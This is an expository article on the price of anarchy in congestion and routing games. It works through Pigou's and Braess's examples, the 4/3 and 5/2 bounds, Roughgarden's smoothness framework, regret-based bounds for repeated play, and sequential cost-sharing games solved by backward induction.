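# Price of anarchy in sequential, repeated and large-population games

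## Equilibrium, social cost and the price of anarchy

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, the price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members choose for themselves without coordination. It is the total cost to the group in the worst equilibrium, an outcome in which no member has a reason to change their own choice, divided by the lowest total cost a planner could reach by dictating every choice. A price of 1 means that selfish choices add nothing to the lowest possible total, and a price of 2 means that they can double it. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, but the same calculation applies to data crossing a network or jobs sharing machines.

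*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) introduced the idea in its present form. It proposed a ratio to measure how much performance is lost when users and service providers act without a central authority, as they do on the Internet. Computer science already had similar ratios for the loss from limited computing power, in approximation algorithms, and from not knowing the future, in online algorithms. Earlier work had mostly compared the optimum with the best stable outcome of a game, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. They called the measure the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in 2001, and the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009) adopted it, as it had become the standard term by then.

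### Games, equilibria and social cost

A cost-minimisation game has k players. Each player i picks a strategy s_i from a set of options, and the full list of choices, s, is an outcome. Player i then pays a cost C_i(s), which can depend on everybody's choice. An outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can pay less by switching alone:

C_i(s) ≤ C_i(s′_i, s_−i) for every player i and every alternative s′_i,

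where s_−i stands for the choices of everyone except i. Some games have no such outcome; in rock-paper-scissors somebody always wants to switch. In a mixed Nash equilibrium each player picks at random, independently of the others, and no player can lower their expected cost by changing their own odds. Every finite game has at least one of these.

The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all players' costs, C(s) = C_1(s) + … + C_k(s), and

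price of anarchy = (social cost of the worst equilibrium) / (lowest social cost of any outcome).

An upper bound on this ratio holds for every equilibrium, so it applies whichever one the players reach, but it assumes that they reach one. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) points out that players may fail to coordinate on one of several equilibria, or that finding an equilibrium may be computationally intractable.

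The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria are included. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and the cost of a road to each driver on it equals the number of drivers on it. Taking different roads is both a pure equilibrium and the optimum, and gives each driver a cost of 1. If each driver instead tosses a coin, neither can lower their expected cost by favouring one road, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Each driver's expected cost is then 1 for their own car plus 1/2 for the even chance that the other driver chooses the same road. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 over pure equilibria and 3/2 over mixed ones.

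The price of anarchy also depends on how cost is measured. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined social cost as the expected load on the busiest link, not the sum of the players' costs. With two drivers and two roads, both measures give 3/2, but with m players on m links they differ. If everyone picks a link at random, each player's expected cost is 2 − 1/m, so the sum of costs stays below twice the optimum, while the expected load on the busiest link grows without limit, roughly as log m / log log m. The sum is the standard measure in later work on roads and networks, and "social cost" means the sum from here on.

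### Congestion games and their potential function

Both road examples are congestion games, a class that the economist Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. A congestion game has a set of resources, such as roads, and each strategy is a subset of them, such as a route. Resource e has a cost function c_e, and each of its users incurs a cost of c_e(x_e), where the load x_e is the number of users. A player's cost is the sum over the resources they use. Since x_e players each incur c_e(x_e), the social cost is the sum of x_e · c_e(x_e) over all resources. In the most studied case the costs are affine, c_e(x) = a_e·x + b_e, with a_e and b_e nonnegative. For a road, b_e is the travel time when it is empty and a_e is the delay that each car adds.

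Rosenthal showed that these games always have a pure equilibrium. His tool was a potential function, a single number attached to each outcome:

Φ(s) = sum over resources e of [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(x_e)].

When one player switches route, Φ gains the term c_e(x_e + 1) for each resource they join and loses the term c_e(x_e) for each one they leave, which is exactly the change in the player's own cost. Because there are finitely many outcomes, one of them has the lowest Φ, and no player can gain by switching from it. Each improving switch lowers Φ, so players who improve their routes one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium.

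Inefficiency arises because the potential Φ differs from the social cost. When the two drivers above share a road, Φ is 1 + 2 = 3 and the social cost is 4. If one moves to the empty road, Φ and that driver's own cost each fall by 1, but the social cost falls by 2 because the other driver's trip is also faster. Drivers who switch selfishly lower Φ but ignore their effect on other drivers' costs. The potential argument requires players of equal size, however. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives a network on which two players, one with twice the traffic of the other, have no pure equilibrium.

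### Negligible players and Pigou's two roads

The games so far have been atomic, meaning that each player adds a noticeable amount to the load. In a non-atomic game, a continuum of players share the traffic and each has a negligible effect. An equilibrium of a non-atomic routing game is called a Wardrop equilibrium, in which every route that carries traffic has the lowest cost available to its travellers. The potential function now uses the integral of c_e from 0 to x_e instead of the sum. Since costs never fall as load rises, this function is convex, and all Wardrop equilibria of a given game have the same social cost.

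The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic must get from one place to another, and two roads connect them. The wide road always costs 1. The narrow road costs x, the share of the traffic on it. The narrow road never costs more than 1, so at equilibrium everybody takes it, everybody pays 1, and the social cost is 1. A planner who puts a share x on the narrow road gets a social cost of

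x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Nobody is worse off under the planner's split than at equilibrium, since half the drivers still have a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 1/2. The split is unstable, however, because any driver on the wide road can halve their cost by switching to the narrow one. An extra driver on the narrow road has a cost of x but also slows the share x of drivers already there, so the full cost of adding that driver is 2x. The planner stops adding drivers to the narrow road when 2x reaches 1, while selfish drivers keep joining it until x reaches 1.

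The ratio rises as the cost function of the narrow road gets steeper. It is about 1.63 when the cost is x², and when the cost is xᵖ it grows without limit as p increases, roughly as p / ln p.

### The two benchmark bounds

When costs are affine, the price of anarchy in any non-atomic network is at most 4/3, which is its value in Pigou's two-road network. Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, credit this bound to Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos.

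Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower, also gives a price of anarchy of 4/3. Two routes each have one stretch that takes time 1 and one that takes time equal to the fraction of drivers using it, in opposite orders. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 3/2. Adding a link with zero travel time between the midpoints lets drivers combine the two load-dependent stretches. At equilibrium they all do, and every trip takes 2, although it would still take 3/2 if everyone ignored the link.

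For atomic games with affine costs and players of equal size, the bound is 5/2. Correa and colleagues credit it to separate papers by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein and by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias. The proof appears with the smoothness inequality in the next section, but four drivers are enough to reach the bound. Three towns, u, v and w, have one-way roads in both directions between every pair. The two roads into u are free, and each of the other four has a cost equal to the number of cars on it. The drivers want to go from u to v, from u to w, from v to w and from w to v. If they all take the direct road, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If each goes through the third town instead, the roads out of u carry two cars each and the roads between v and w carry one each. The two drivers who start at u then have a cost of 3 each, the other two have a cost of 2 each, and the total is 10.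 This is an equilibrium, since any driver who switched to the direct road would have the same cost as now. The ratio is 10/4 = 5/2.

Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that both bounds, 4/3 for many tiny players and 5/2 for a few large ones, are tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds. The section on small players explains why the two differ.

Both figures depend on a_e and b_e being nonnegative. If each of the two identical roads from earlier has cost x − 0.99, a driver alone on a road has a cost of 0.01, and two drivers sharing a road have a cost of 1.01 each. The cost is therefore positive and increasing for one or two drivers. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, with an expected cost of 0.51 each against an optimum of 0.01, a ratio of 51. Moving the constant closer to −1 makes the ratio arbitrarily large. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*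 (2026) proves that the same failure occurs with pure equilibria, in games with two players, two strategies each and four resources. Fitting straight lines to measured traffic delays could easily produce a negative constant, and the bounds would then not apply.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

People who drive to work every day do not start at an equilibrium, and may never reach one. Regret gives a weaker standard for their behaviour. Over T rounds, a player's regret is

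(total cost actually paid) − (total cost of the best single action, used in every round),

where the comparison keeps the other players' moves as they were. Play is no-regret if each player's regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

The matching equilibrium concept is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over outcomes under which no player expects to gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. It is called coarse because the player must commit before learning which action the draw has assigned to them. The distribution can correlate players' choices, and mixed Nash equilibria are the special case in which the choices are independent. If all players have vanishing regret, the distribution of outcomes over the rounds played approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because the equilibrium condition for this distribution is the low-regret condition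 averaged over rounds.

The example of two drivers and two identical roads, where each road's cost equals its load, shows which outcomes the condition allows. In all three patterns below, each driver spends half the rounds on each road, so a driver who always used the same road would share it with the other driver half the time and have an average cost of 3/2.

| Pattern of play | Average cost per driver | Regret per round | Coarse correlated equilibrium? |
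|---|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin every round | 3/2 | 0 | Yes |
| They swap roads every round and never meet | 1 | −1/2 | Yes |
| They swap roads every round and always meet | 2 | +1/2 | No |

A weaker equilibrium concept admits more equilibria, so the worst-case ratio can only rise or stay the same. For affine congestion games, the bound stays at 5/2 because of the smoothness inequality.

### Three settings that share a vocabulary

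"Sequential" and "repeated" can each describe several kinds of game, and results for one kind often fail for another.

In one setting, players move once each, in turn, after seeing the earlier choices. A strategy is a plan for every possible sequence of earlier moves. The usual solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the plans remain an equilibrium after any sequence, including those that never occur. The sequential price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst such outcome, over all orders of play, divided by the optimal social cost. With two players, foresight helps to avoid the bad equilibria of simultaneous play, as researchers had hoped, and Correa and colleagues find a ratio of 7/5 when both travel between the same two points. With n players, however, the ratio can grow at least in proportion to the square root of n, while the ratio for simultaneous play never exceeds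 5/2.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round, and can reward or threaten one another based on what happened before. Take four drivers on Pigou's roads, with the narrow road costing a quarter of its load. If all four use it every day, each pays 1. If they instead take the wide road in pairs on alternate days, each pays 3/4 on average. A driver who skips a turn on the wide road saves 1/4 that day, but if the others respond by using the narrow road for good, that driver pays 1 on the next day instead of 1/2. Drivers who care enough about future costs therefore keep to the rota. Threats can also sustain outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the stage game. Repetition can improve the best equilibrium but never lowers the price of anarchy, because playing a stage-game equilibrium in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated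 game, and the price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium. Threats and rewards work less well in large populations when players observe only the total load on each road, since the others cannot detect one negligible driver breaking the rota.

In the learning setting, players also repeat a stage game, but they choose each action by a rule based on past costs. They make no threats and do not consider how others will respond. The most common rule, multiplicative weights update, reduces each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's last cost, and the step size determines how strongly it reacts. Play may be out of equilibrium at any given time, so the price of anarchy may not describe it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) defines a separate "Price of Learning" to measure the inefficiency of the learning process at each point in time.

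A large population brings equilibria close to the optimum here, but it can also keep learners from reaching one. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, raise the number of drivers on the two identical roads from 2 to an even number N. In the worst equilibrium, each driver still chooses by coin toss and has an expected cost of (N + 1)/2, against N/2 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy falls from 3/2 to 1 + 1/N. But the cost of a crowded road also rises with N, and learners with a fixed step size all react to it at once, leaving that road and crowding the other. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any fixed step size, however small, a large enough population never settles, and that on two identical roads the long-run average cost approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value.

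## The smoothness inequality and what it proves about repeated play

The 5/2 bound on the price of anarchy in affine congestion games was first proved for pure equilibria, but it also holds when drivers randomize their routes in equilibrium or simply keep their regret low. It extends to these cases because the proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, and in a weak form. In 2009 Roughgarden isolated the rest of the argument, an inequality that holds at every outcome of the game, and called games that satisfy it smooth.

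A cost-minimisation game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every pair of outcomes s and s* satisfies

C_1(s*_1, s_−1) + … + C_k(s*_k, s_−k) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s),

with λ > 0 and μ < 1. The left side adds up k separate experiments. Start from s, move player 1 alone to the action that player has in s*, and note the player's new cost. Put player 1 back, do the same with player 2, and so on. The right side is a weighted sum of the social costs of the two outcomes. In most uses s is what the players actually do and s* is the optimum. When λ and μ are small, players cannot raise one another's costs by much.

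### The bound in three lines

Let s be a pure Nash equilibrium of a smooth game and s* an optimal outcome. Then

C(s) = C_1(s) + … + C_k(s)
≤ C_1(s*_1, s_−1) + … + C_k(s*_k, s_−k)
≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The first line is the definition of social cost. The second applies the equilibrium condition once to each player: nobody can pay less by switching alone, so in particular nobody can pay less by switching to their action in s*. The third line is the smoothness inequality. Subtracting μ · C(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ, which is positive, gives

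C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

The proof doesn't require players to know the optimum, because at an equilibrium no player gains from any switch, including the one the proof uses for that player. A proof that tailored the switches to the particular equilibrium might give a tighter bound. But the third line holds whether or not s is an equilibrium, and the extensions below depend on that.

### Why affine congestion games give 5/2

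Take two outcomes s and s* of an affine congestion game, and let x_e and x*_e be the loads on resource e. A player who switches alone to s*_i finds at most x_e + 1 users on each resource there, counting themselves. Exactly x*_e players have resource e in their s* action, so the left side of the smoothness inequality is at most

the sum over e of x*_e · (a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e).

To compare this with the two social costs, we need a fact about whole numbers. For all nonnegative integers y and z,

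y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging turns this into z² − 3yz + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left side is z². If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is zero at z = 1 and z = 2 and positive at every other integer. If y is 2 or more, the left side is a quadratic in z with negative discriminant 12y − 11y², so it is positive for every z. The inequality fails for some fractions, such as y = 1 and z = 3/2.

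We now set y = x*_e and z = x_e and multiply by a_e. The constant terms satisfy b_e x*_e ≤ (5/3)b_e x*_e + (1/3)b_e x_e only because b_e is nonnegative. Summing over all resources gives the upper bound (5/3) · C(s*) + (1/3) · C(s). Every affine congestion game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

The values λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 give the lowest possible ratio λ/(1 − μ). Gairing (2014), in *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games*, plots the choice in the plane of λ and μ, where each pair of equilibrium and optimal loads rules out the points on one side of a line. For a resource whose cost equals its load, an equilibrium load of 1 against an optimal load of 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and a load of 2 against 1 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. The ratio rises with μ along the first line and falls along the second, so it is lowest where they cross, at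 λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

### Three players who reach the bound

We can also use those two pairs of loads to build the worst game. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's 2005 paper *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* gives an example with three players and six resources, where each resource has a cost equal to its load. Each player has a short action and a long one.

| Player | Short action | Long action |
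|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1, g1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | h2, g2 | g3, h3, h1 |
| 3 | h3, g3 | g1, h1, h2 |

If everyone takes the short action, no two players share a resource, so each has cost 2 and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long action, each g resource has one user and each h resource has two, so each player has cost 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. If player 1 alone switches back to h1 and g1, it shares h1 with players 2 and 3 and g1 with player 3, so its cost is 3 + 2 = 5, the same as before. By symmetry, the long actions are an equilibrium, and the ratio of total costs is 15/6 = 5/2. Each player is indifferent to switching, so the example does not show whether learners would stay at this equilibrium.

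The optimal load is 1 on every resource, and the equilibrium load is 1 or 2. At these loads, the integer inequality and all three lines of the proof hold with equality.

With two players, the worst ratio is 2 rather than 5/2. The ratio is also lower when all players have the same set of actions. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the price of anarchy for n such players is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), which is 13/7 for three players and approaches 5/2 as n grows. They left open whether road networks with a common start and destination can have ratios this high, and Correa, de Jong and colleagues later proved that they can.

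### Mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose that the outcome is random, drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium σ. Each player's expected cost is at most the expected cost of committing in advance to any fixed action, and the player's action in s* is one such action. So the three lines go through with expectations:

E[C(s)] = the sum over i of E[C_i(s)]
≤ the sum over i of E[C_i(s*_i, s_−i)]
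≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · E[C(s)].

The last line applies the smoothness inequality to each outcome that σ might produce and then averages. This is valid because the inequality holds for all outcomes, including those far from any equilibrium. The bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before.

Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying after hearing it.

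Roughgarden's paper gives an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, whose cost equals the load. A mediator picks either the even resources or the odd ones, then puts two players at random on one of the three and one player on each of the others. The expected cost is 3/2, and a player who commits in advance to any single resource also expects 3/2. But a player told to use resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and could move there for a cost of 1. The smoothness bound still applies to this equilibrium.

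Averaging only at the end of the proof also gives a tighter bound. For mixed equilibria, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias at first obtained only (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, because they worked with expected loads, which can be fractions, and so needed weaker constants than 5/3 and 1/3. The smoothness proof uses the loads in each realised outcome, which are whole numbers, so the bound stays at 5/2.

The argument also does not require a pure equilibrium to exist. Games in which some players have more traffic than others may have no pure equilibrium, but they can still be smooth, and the bound then applies to their mixed equilibria.

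The proof also works when players are slightly careless. If no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, that factor appears in the second line of the proof, and the bound for affine games becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for ε below 2. With ε = 0.1, when players ignore savings of up to about a tenth, the bound is about 2.89. A further variant shows that every pure equilibrium of an affine congestion game costs no more than the best outcome with two copies of every player.

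### The version for repeated play

Now let the players play the game T times, with outcomes s¹, …, s^T, and suppose nothing about equilibrium. For each player and round define

δ_i(t) = C_i(sᵗ) − C_i(s*_i, sᵗ_−i),

the amount that player i would have saved in round t by taking their optimal action while everyone else did what they did. It can be negative. The social cost of round t is the sum of the players' hypothetical costs plus the sum of these savings, so smoothness gives

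C(sᵗ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(sᵗ) + δ_1(t) + … + δ_k(t).

Solve for C(sᵗ) and average over the rounds. Player i's savings, added up over all rounds, are the regret against one particular fixed action, so they are at most R_i, the regret against the best one. Therefore

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (average total regret)/(1 − μ),

where the average total regret is (R_1 + … + R_k)/T. For affine congestion games this is 5/2 times the optimum plus 3/2 times the average total regret. Suppose that the best possible total for 100 drivers is 1,000 minutes a day, and that each driver's regret averages half a minute a day. The total regret is 50 minutes, and the drivers spend at most 2,500 + 75 = 2,575 minutes a day on average.

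If play is no-regret, the second term tends to zero at a rate that depends on the learning rule, and the bound approaches the equilibrium bound. The inequality holds whatever rule the players follow, even if they follow none, but it bounds only the average over rounds. Single rounds can be much worse, and play can cycle forever.

Avrim Blum, MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth were the first to prove bounds of this kind, in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). The price of total anarchy is the ratio of the average cost of no-regret play to the optimal cost. They reworked existing proofs one game at a time, and Roughgarden's theorem replaced this with a single condition to check. They also proved bounds that hold when some players behave arbitrarily. In a class of games that includes competition over where to build facilities, total welfare is still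 at least half of what the no-regret players could have achieved on their own. Congestion games have no such guarantee because a few erratic drivers can slow everybody, so the bound there includes a term for what those drivers do.

Players who switch one at a time, each to their best reply, can also come under the bound long before they reach an equilibrium. Suppose the player with the most to gain always moves next. If the δ_i at the current outcome s add up to less than ε(1 − μ)C(s), the inequality above puts the social cost within λ/((1 − μ)(1 − ε)) times the optimum. If they add up to more, the mover saves at least 1/k of that sum, and the potential Φ falls by the same amount. Since Φ never exceeds the social cost in a congestion game, it falls by at least a fraction ε(1 − μ)/k of its value, so this can happen only a limited number of times. With 100 drivers, affine costs, ε = 0.1 and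 a starting potential ten times its minimum, at most about 3,450 moves start from an outcome that costs more than 2.78 times the optimum. These outcomes need not all come first, because a selfish move can raise the social cost. If the players move in an unlucky order instead, they can need exponentially many moves to reach any reasonable outcome.

### Where the smoothness bound is too high

Roughgarden proved that smoothness bounds are tight for congestion games as a class. For any set of nondecreasing cost functions, the best smoothness bound equals the worst ratio over pure equilibria of games built from those functions, so a proof that used more of the equilibrium condition could not give a better bound.

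This fails for narrower classes. If every player chooses one of several parallel roads with affine costs, as in the example of two drivers and two roads, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is exactly 4/3. A smoothness bound also covers the drivers who tossed coins, whose ratio was 3/2, so no choice of λ and μ can prove 4/3. The known proofs of 4/3 use properties specific to pure equilibria, for example that some of them minimise the potential.

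Smoothness can also fail completely. In network formation games, players pay to build links and want short paths to everyone else, and every player's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. Switching a single player from their equilibrium action to their action in the social optimum can disconnect the network. The left side of the smoothness inequality is then infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy it. Researchers have still proved useful bounds for the pure equilibria of these games by other means.

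Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness* (2010), worked out exactly which distributions of play a smoothness bound describes. They treated the search for the worst one as a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the outcomes, the aim is to maximise the expected social cost, and the only constraint on behaviour is

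E[C(s)] ≤ the sum over i of E[C_i(s*_i, s_−i)].

Every linear program that maximises one quantity has a dual that minimises another and has the same optimal value. Here the dual is to find the λ and μ that minimise λ/(1 − μ). So the best smoothness bound for a game equals the worst expected cost, relative to the optimum, when the only constraint is that the players' regrets against their optimal actions add up to zero or less. This constraint is weaker than coarse correlated equilibrium, because one player may have a large regret if another has an equally large negative one.

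A simplified version of their example shows how much this can matter. A large job of size 2 and a small job of size 1 each choose between two machines. Under loads of 1, 2 and 3, machine 1 takes time 1, 2 and 3, while machine 2 takes 1, 2 and 100. The optimum puts the large job on machine 1 and the small one on machine 2, for a total time of 3, and swapping them also gives 3. If both choose machine 2, the total is 200, and the large job could cut its time from 100 to 2 by moving to machine 1. In the swapped outcome, the small job takes 1 on machine 1, but would take 100 if it played its optimal action and joined the large job on machine 2. The small job's negative regret here can offset the large job's positive regret when both choose machine 2, so the smoothness constraint lets both jobs choose machine 2 slightly more than half the time, with an average total of about 102. If each job's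 regret must be zero or less, the average total cannot exceed about 6.

Nadav and Roughgarden therefore propose a finer method that uses a separate multiplier for each player instead of the single number 1/(1 − μ). It can prove lower bounds for coarse correlated equilibria, and its advantage grows without limit as the 100 in the example increases. In games where all players have the same actions and the same costs, the extra multipliers give no improvement.

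Even coarse correlated equilibrium is a permissive standard. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* describes no-regret algorithms whose play converges to outcomes made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The bound still holds for such play, but the price of anarchy then partly measures behaviour that few people would expect from sensible players.

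### Exact bounds from linear programs

Smoothness has another weakness when players' private costs differ from the social cost. Road tolls are the usual example. A toll changes which route a driver prefers, but the money is a transfer, so the social cost is still the total delay. Suppose every driver in an affine game pays a toll equal to their own delay. All private costs double, so the equilibria and the true price of anarchy of 5/2 stay the same. But the constants in the smoothness inequality also double, to 10/3 and 2/3, so the bound becomes (10/3) ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 10. The best choice of λ and μ only lowers it to 22/3. With rebates, which make private costs add up to less than the social cost, the original method does not apply.

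Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, repair this by changing the left side. Write J_i for the cost that player i acts on, toll included, and C for the social cost. Their condition is

the sum over i of [J_i(s*_i, s_−i) − J_i(s)] + C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

At an equilibrium each bracket is nonnegative, so C(s) is at most the left side, and the bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. The condition uses only differences in private cost, so a fixed fee has no effect. Doubling every private cost no longer changes the best bound either. When private costs add up to the social cost, the condition is the same as the original one.

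Finding the best λ and μ is still hard if it requires checking every pair of outcomes in every game. In congestion games the check reduces to single resources, because costs are sums over resources. Vittorio Bilò proposed a small linear program that describes each resource by two numbers, its load in the equilibrium and its load in the optimum. Chandan and colleagues add a third, the number of players who use the resource in both outcomes. Their program has two unknowns, and its number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of players. They prove that it gives the exact price of anarchy for congestion games with or without tolls.

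The third number matters even with two players and no tolls. Bilò's program gives 2.5 for affine games, but the exact answer with two players is 2. The worst case for 2.5 needs a player who switches to a resource that two others already occupy, which requires at least three players. The exact program also gives a way to construct a worst-case game. For two players, this game has two A roads, whose cost is twice the load, and two B roads, whose cost equals the load. In the optimum, each player takes their own A road and their own B road, for a total cost of 2 + 1 = 3. In the bad equilibrium, each player takes the other's A road and both B roads, for a total cost of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A player who switched back would share an A road at a cost of 4 and a B road at a cost of 2, which is also 6.

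The same program can design tolls if the private costs are also treated as unknowns. Badly chosen tolls can raise the price of anarchy when a network combines different kinds of road. For example, with at most three players, the price of anarchy is 2.5 for roads whose cost equals their load, and 2 for roads with a constant delay of 1 and a toll that makes drivers face a cost equal to the load. Networks that contain both kinds reach 2.6. With the best tolls, the price of anarchy of a mixed network is never higher than that of the worst kind of road in it.

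All these results, like the original bound, cover coarse correlated equilibria and hence no-regret play. They also share the second line of that bound's proof, in which one player switches strategy while the others keep theirs.

### What breaks when the others react

Suppose that players move in turn. If player i switches to s*_i, the players who come later may respond with new actions r_{i+1}, …, r_k. Subgame perfect equilibrium then guarantees only that

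C_i(s) ≤ C_i(s_1, …, s_{i−1}, s*_i, r_{i+1}, …, r_k).

The smoothness inequality bounds the cost of a different outcome, in which the later players keep s_{i+1}, …, s_k. It still holds, because it depends on the costs and not the order of play, but the second line of the proof no longer leads to it. An early driver may stay on a slow road because later drivers would crowd the faster one in response. The early driver's cost can then be far above C_i(s*_i, s_−i), and the three-line proof does not limit the difference.

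Repeated games with rewards and threats break the same line for a different reason. Regret is calculated with the others' recorded moves held fixed, but in a game where the others respond, those moves would have changed. In the rota on Pigou's roads, four drivers use the wide road in pairs on alternate days, and each has an average travel time of 3/4. Against the others' recorded moves, a driver who always took the narrow road would have had a travel time of 1/2 on one day and 3/4 on the next, an average of 5/8. Each driver therefore has a regret of 1/8 per day. The repeated-play inequality still holds as arithmetic, but its regret term never vanishes because patient drivers keep to the rota.

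## Players who move one after another

Some equilibria of simultaneous games seem to depend on everyone choosing at once, which makes them poor predictions. Ten firms that split the cost of an overpriced machine may all stay with it because any firm that switched alone to a cheaper one would pay slightly more. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, pointed out that real players seldom choose at the same instant. A firm that moves first could take the cheaper machine and rely on the others to follow. They therefore proposed studying the game in which players move in turn, and introduced the sequential price of anarchy, which compares the worst subgame perfect equilibrium of that game with the optimum.

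Each driver's cost depends on the final outcome, so the congestion that later drivers add also raises an early driver's cost. In some other models of sequential routing, a driver's cost depends only on the traffic ahead.

Backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria. It first determines the last player's best action for every possible history. The second-to-last player can then predict the reply to each of their own actions and choose accordingly, and so on back to the first player. An equilibrium therefore always exists, and it is unique if no player ever faces a tie.

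### Solving a cost-sharing game from the end

In a machine cost-sharing game, each player picks one machine from those they can use, and the users of a machine split its fixed cost equally. This is a congestion game in which each user pays less as more players share a machine. Suppose that three players can all use a cheap machine, which costs 1.1, and an expensive one, which costs 3. In simultaneous play, all three using the expensive machine is an equilibrium, since each pays 1 and would pay 1.1 by switching alone.

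When they move in turn, the third player compares these shares:

| Choices of the first two players | Third player's share on the cheap machine | Share on the dear machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | 0.37 | 3.00 | Cheap |
| One of each | 0.55 | 1.50 | Cheap |
| Both dear | 1.10 | 1.00 | Dear |

If the first player takes the expensive machine and the second joins them, the third will too, and each pays 1. If the second player takes the cheap machine instead, the third follows, and those two pay 0.55 each. So the second player takes the cheap machine, as they also do if the first player is already there. The first player would therefore be alone on the expensive machine at a cost of 3, so they take the cheap one. All three end up there at a total cost of 1.1. Moving in turn rules out the bad equilibrium of the simultaneous game, in which everybody stays on the expensive machine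 because everybody else is there.

With n players and machines that cost 1 + ε and n, the same comparison gives a simultaneous price of anarchy of almost n. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that sequential play reduces the ratio to order log n for every machine cost-sharing game with generic costs, meaning that two machines never have equal cost shares, however many users each has.

The proof shows that the equilibrium outcome matches that of a simple greedy procedure. The procedure divides each machine's cost by the number of players who can use it, picks the machine with the lowest result, assigns to it every player who can use it, removes those players, and repeats with the rest. Let r_1 be the first machine chosen and N_1 its players. No player can pay less than c_{r_1}/|N_1|, because no machine has a lower cost per player even when everyone able to use it does so. The last member of N_1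 to move will therefore choose r_1 if the other members have. The member before that knows this and also chooses r_1, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier member. Players outside N_1 cannot use r_1, so their choices do not matter.

Once the members of N_1 are certain to choose r_1, the second greedy machine has the lowest share available to any other player, and the argument repeats. The outcome is the same for every order of play, and players do not need to know the order. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

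The logarithm comes from a standard argument about greedy procedures. When i players remain unassigned, the machines used in the optimum could serve them all for at most the optimal cost, C*. At least one of those machines therefore has a share of at most C*/i, and the greedy share is no higher. Adding C*/n + C*/(n − 1) + … + C*/1 gives a total cost of at most C* times H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 100 players, H_n is about 5.2, compared with almost 100 for simultaneous play.

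The ratio can come as close as we like to H_n. Suppose four players can share a machine that costs 1.01, and player i can instead use a private machine that costs 1/i. Player 4 would rather pay 0.25 for the private machine than a quarter of 1.01. With player 4 gone, player 3 would rather pay 0.333 than a third of 1.01, and so on, until all four use private machines at a total cost of about 2.08, compared with 1.01 if they had shared.

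The outcome depends on the players' foresight as well as the order of moves. Suppose each of n players has a private machine that costs 1, and all can share a common one that costs 1 + ε. Shortsighted players who arrive one by one and look only at current cost shares all choose their private machines, at a total cost of n. Players who reason backward from the last move all use the common machine.

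### What ties do to the gain

The greedy argument works only if each member of a group gains strictly when the others join. Groenland and Schäfer (2018), in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead*, give an example where this fails. Three players choose between two identical machines, and each player's cost is 2 when alone on a machine and 1 when sharing it. Suppose the third player always joins the second, which is always a best response. The second player then has a cost of 1 on either machine, so they may choose the one the first player did not. If they do, the first player ends up alone whichever machine they chose, and the total cost is 4, compared with 3 if all three shared a machine.

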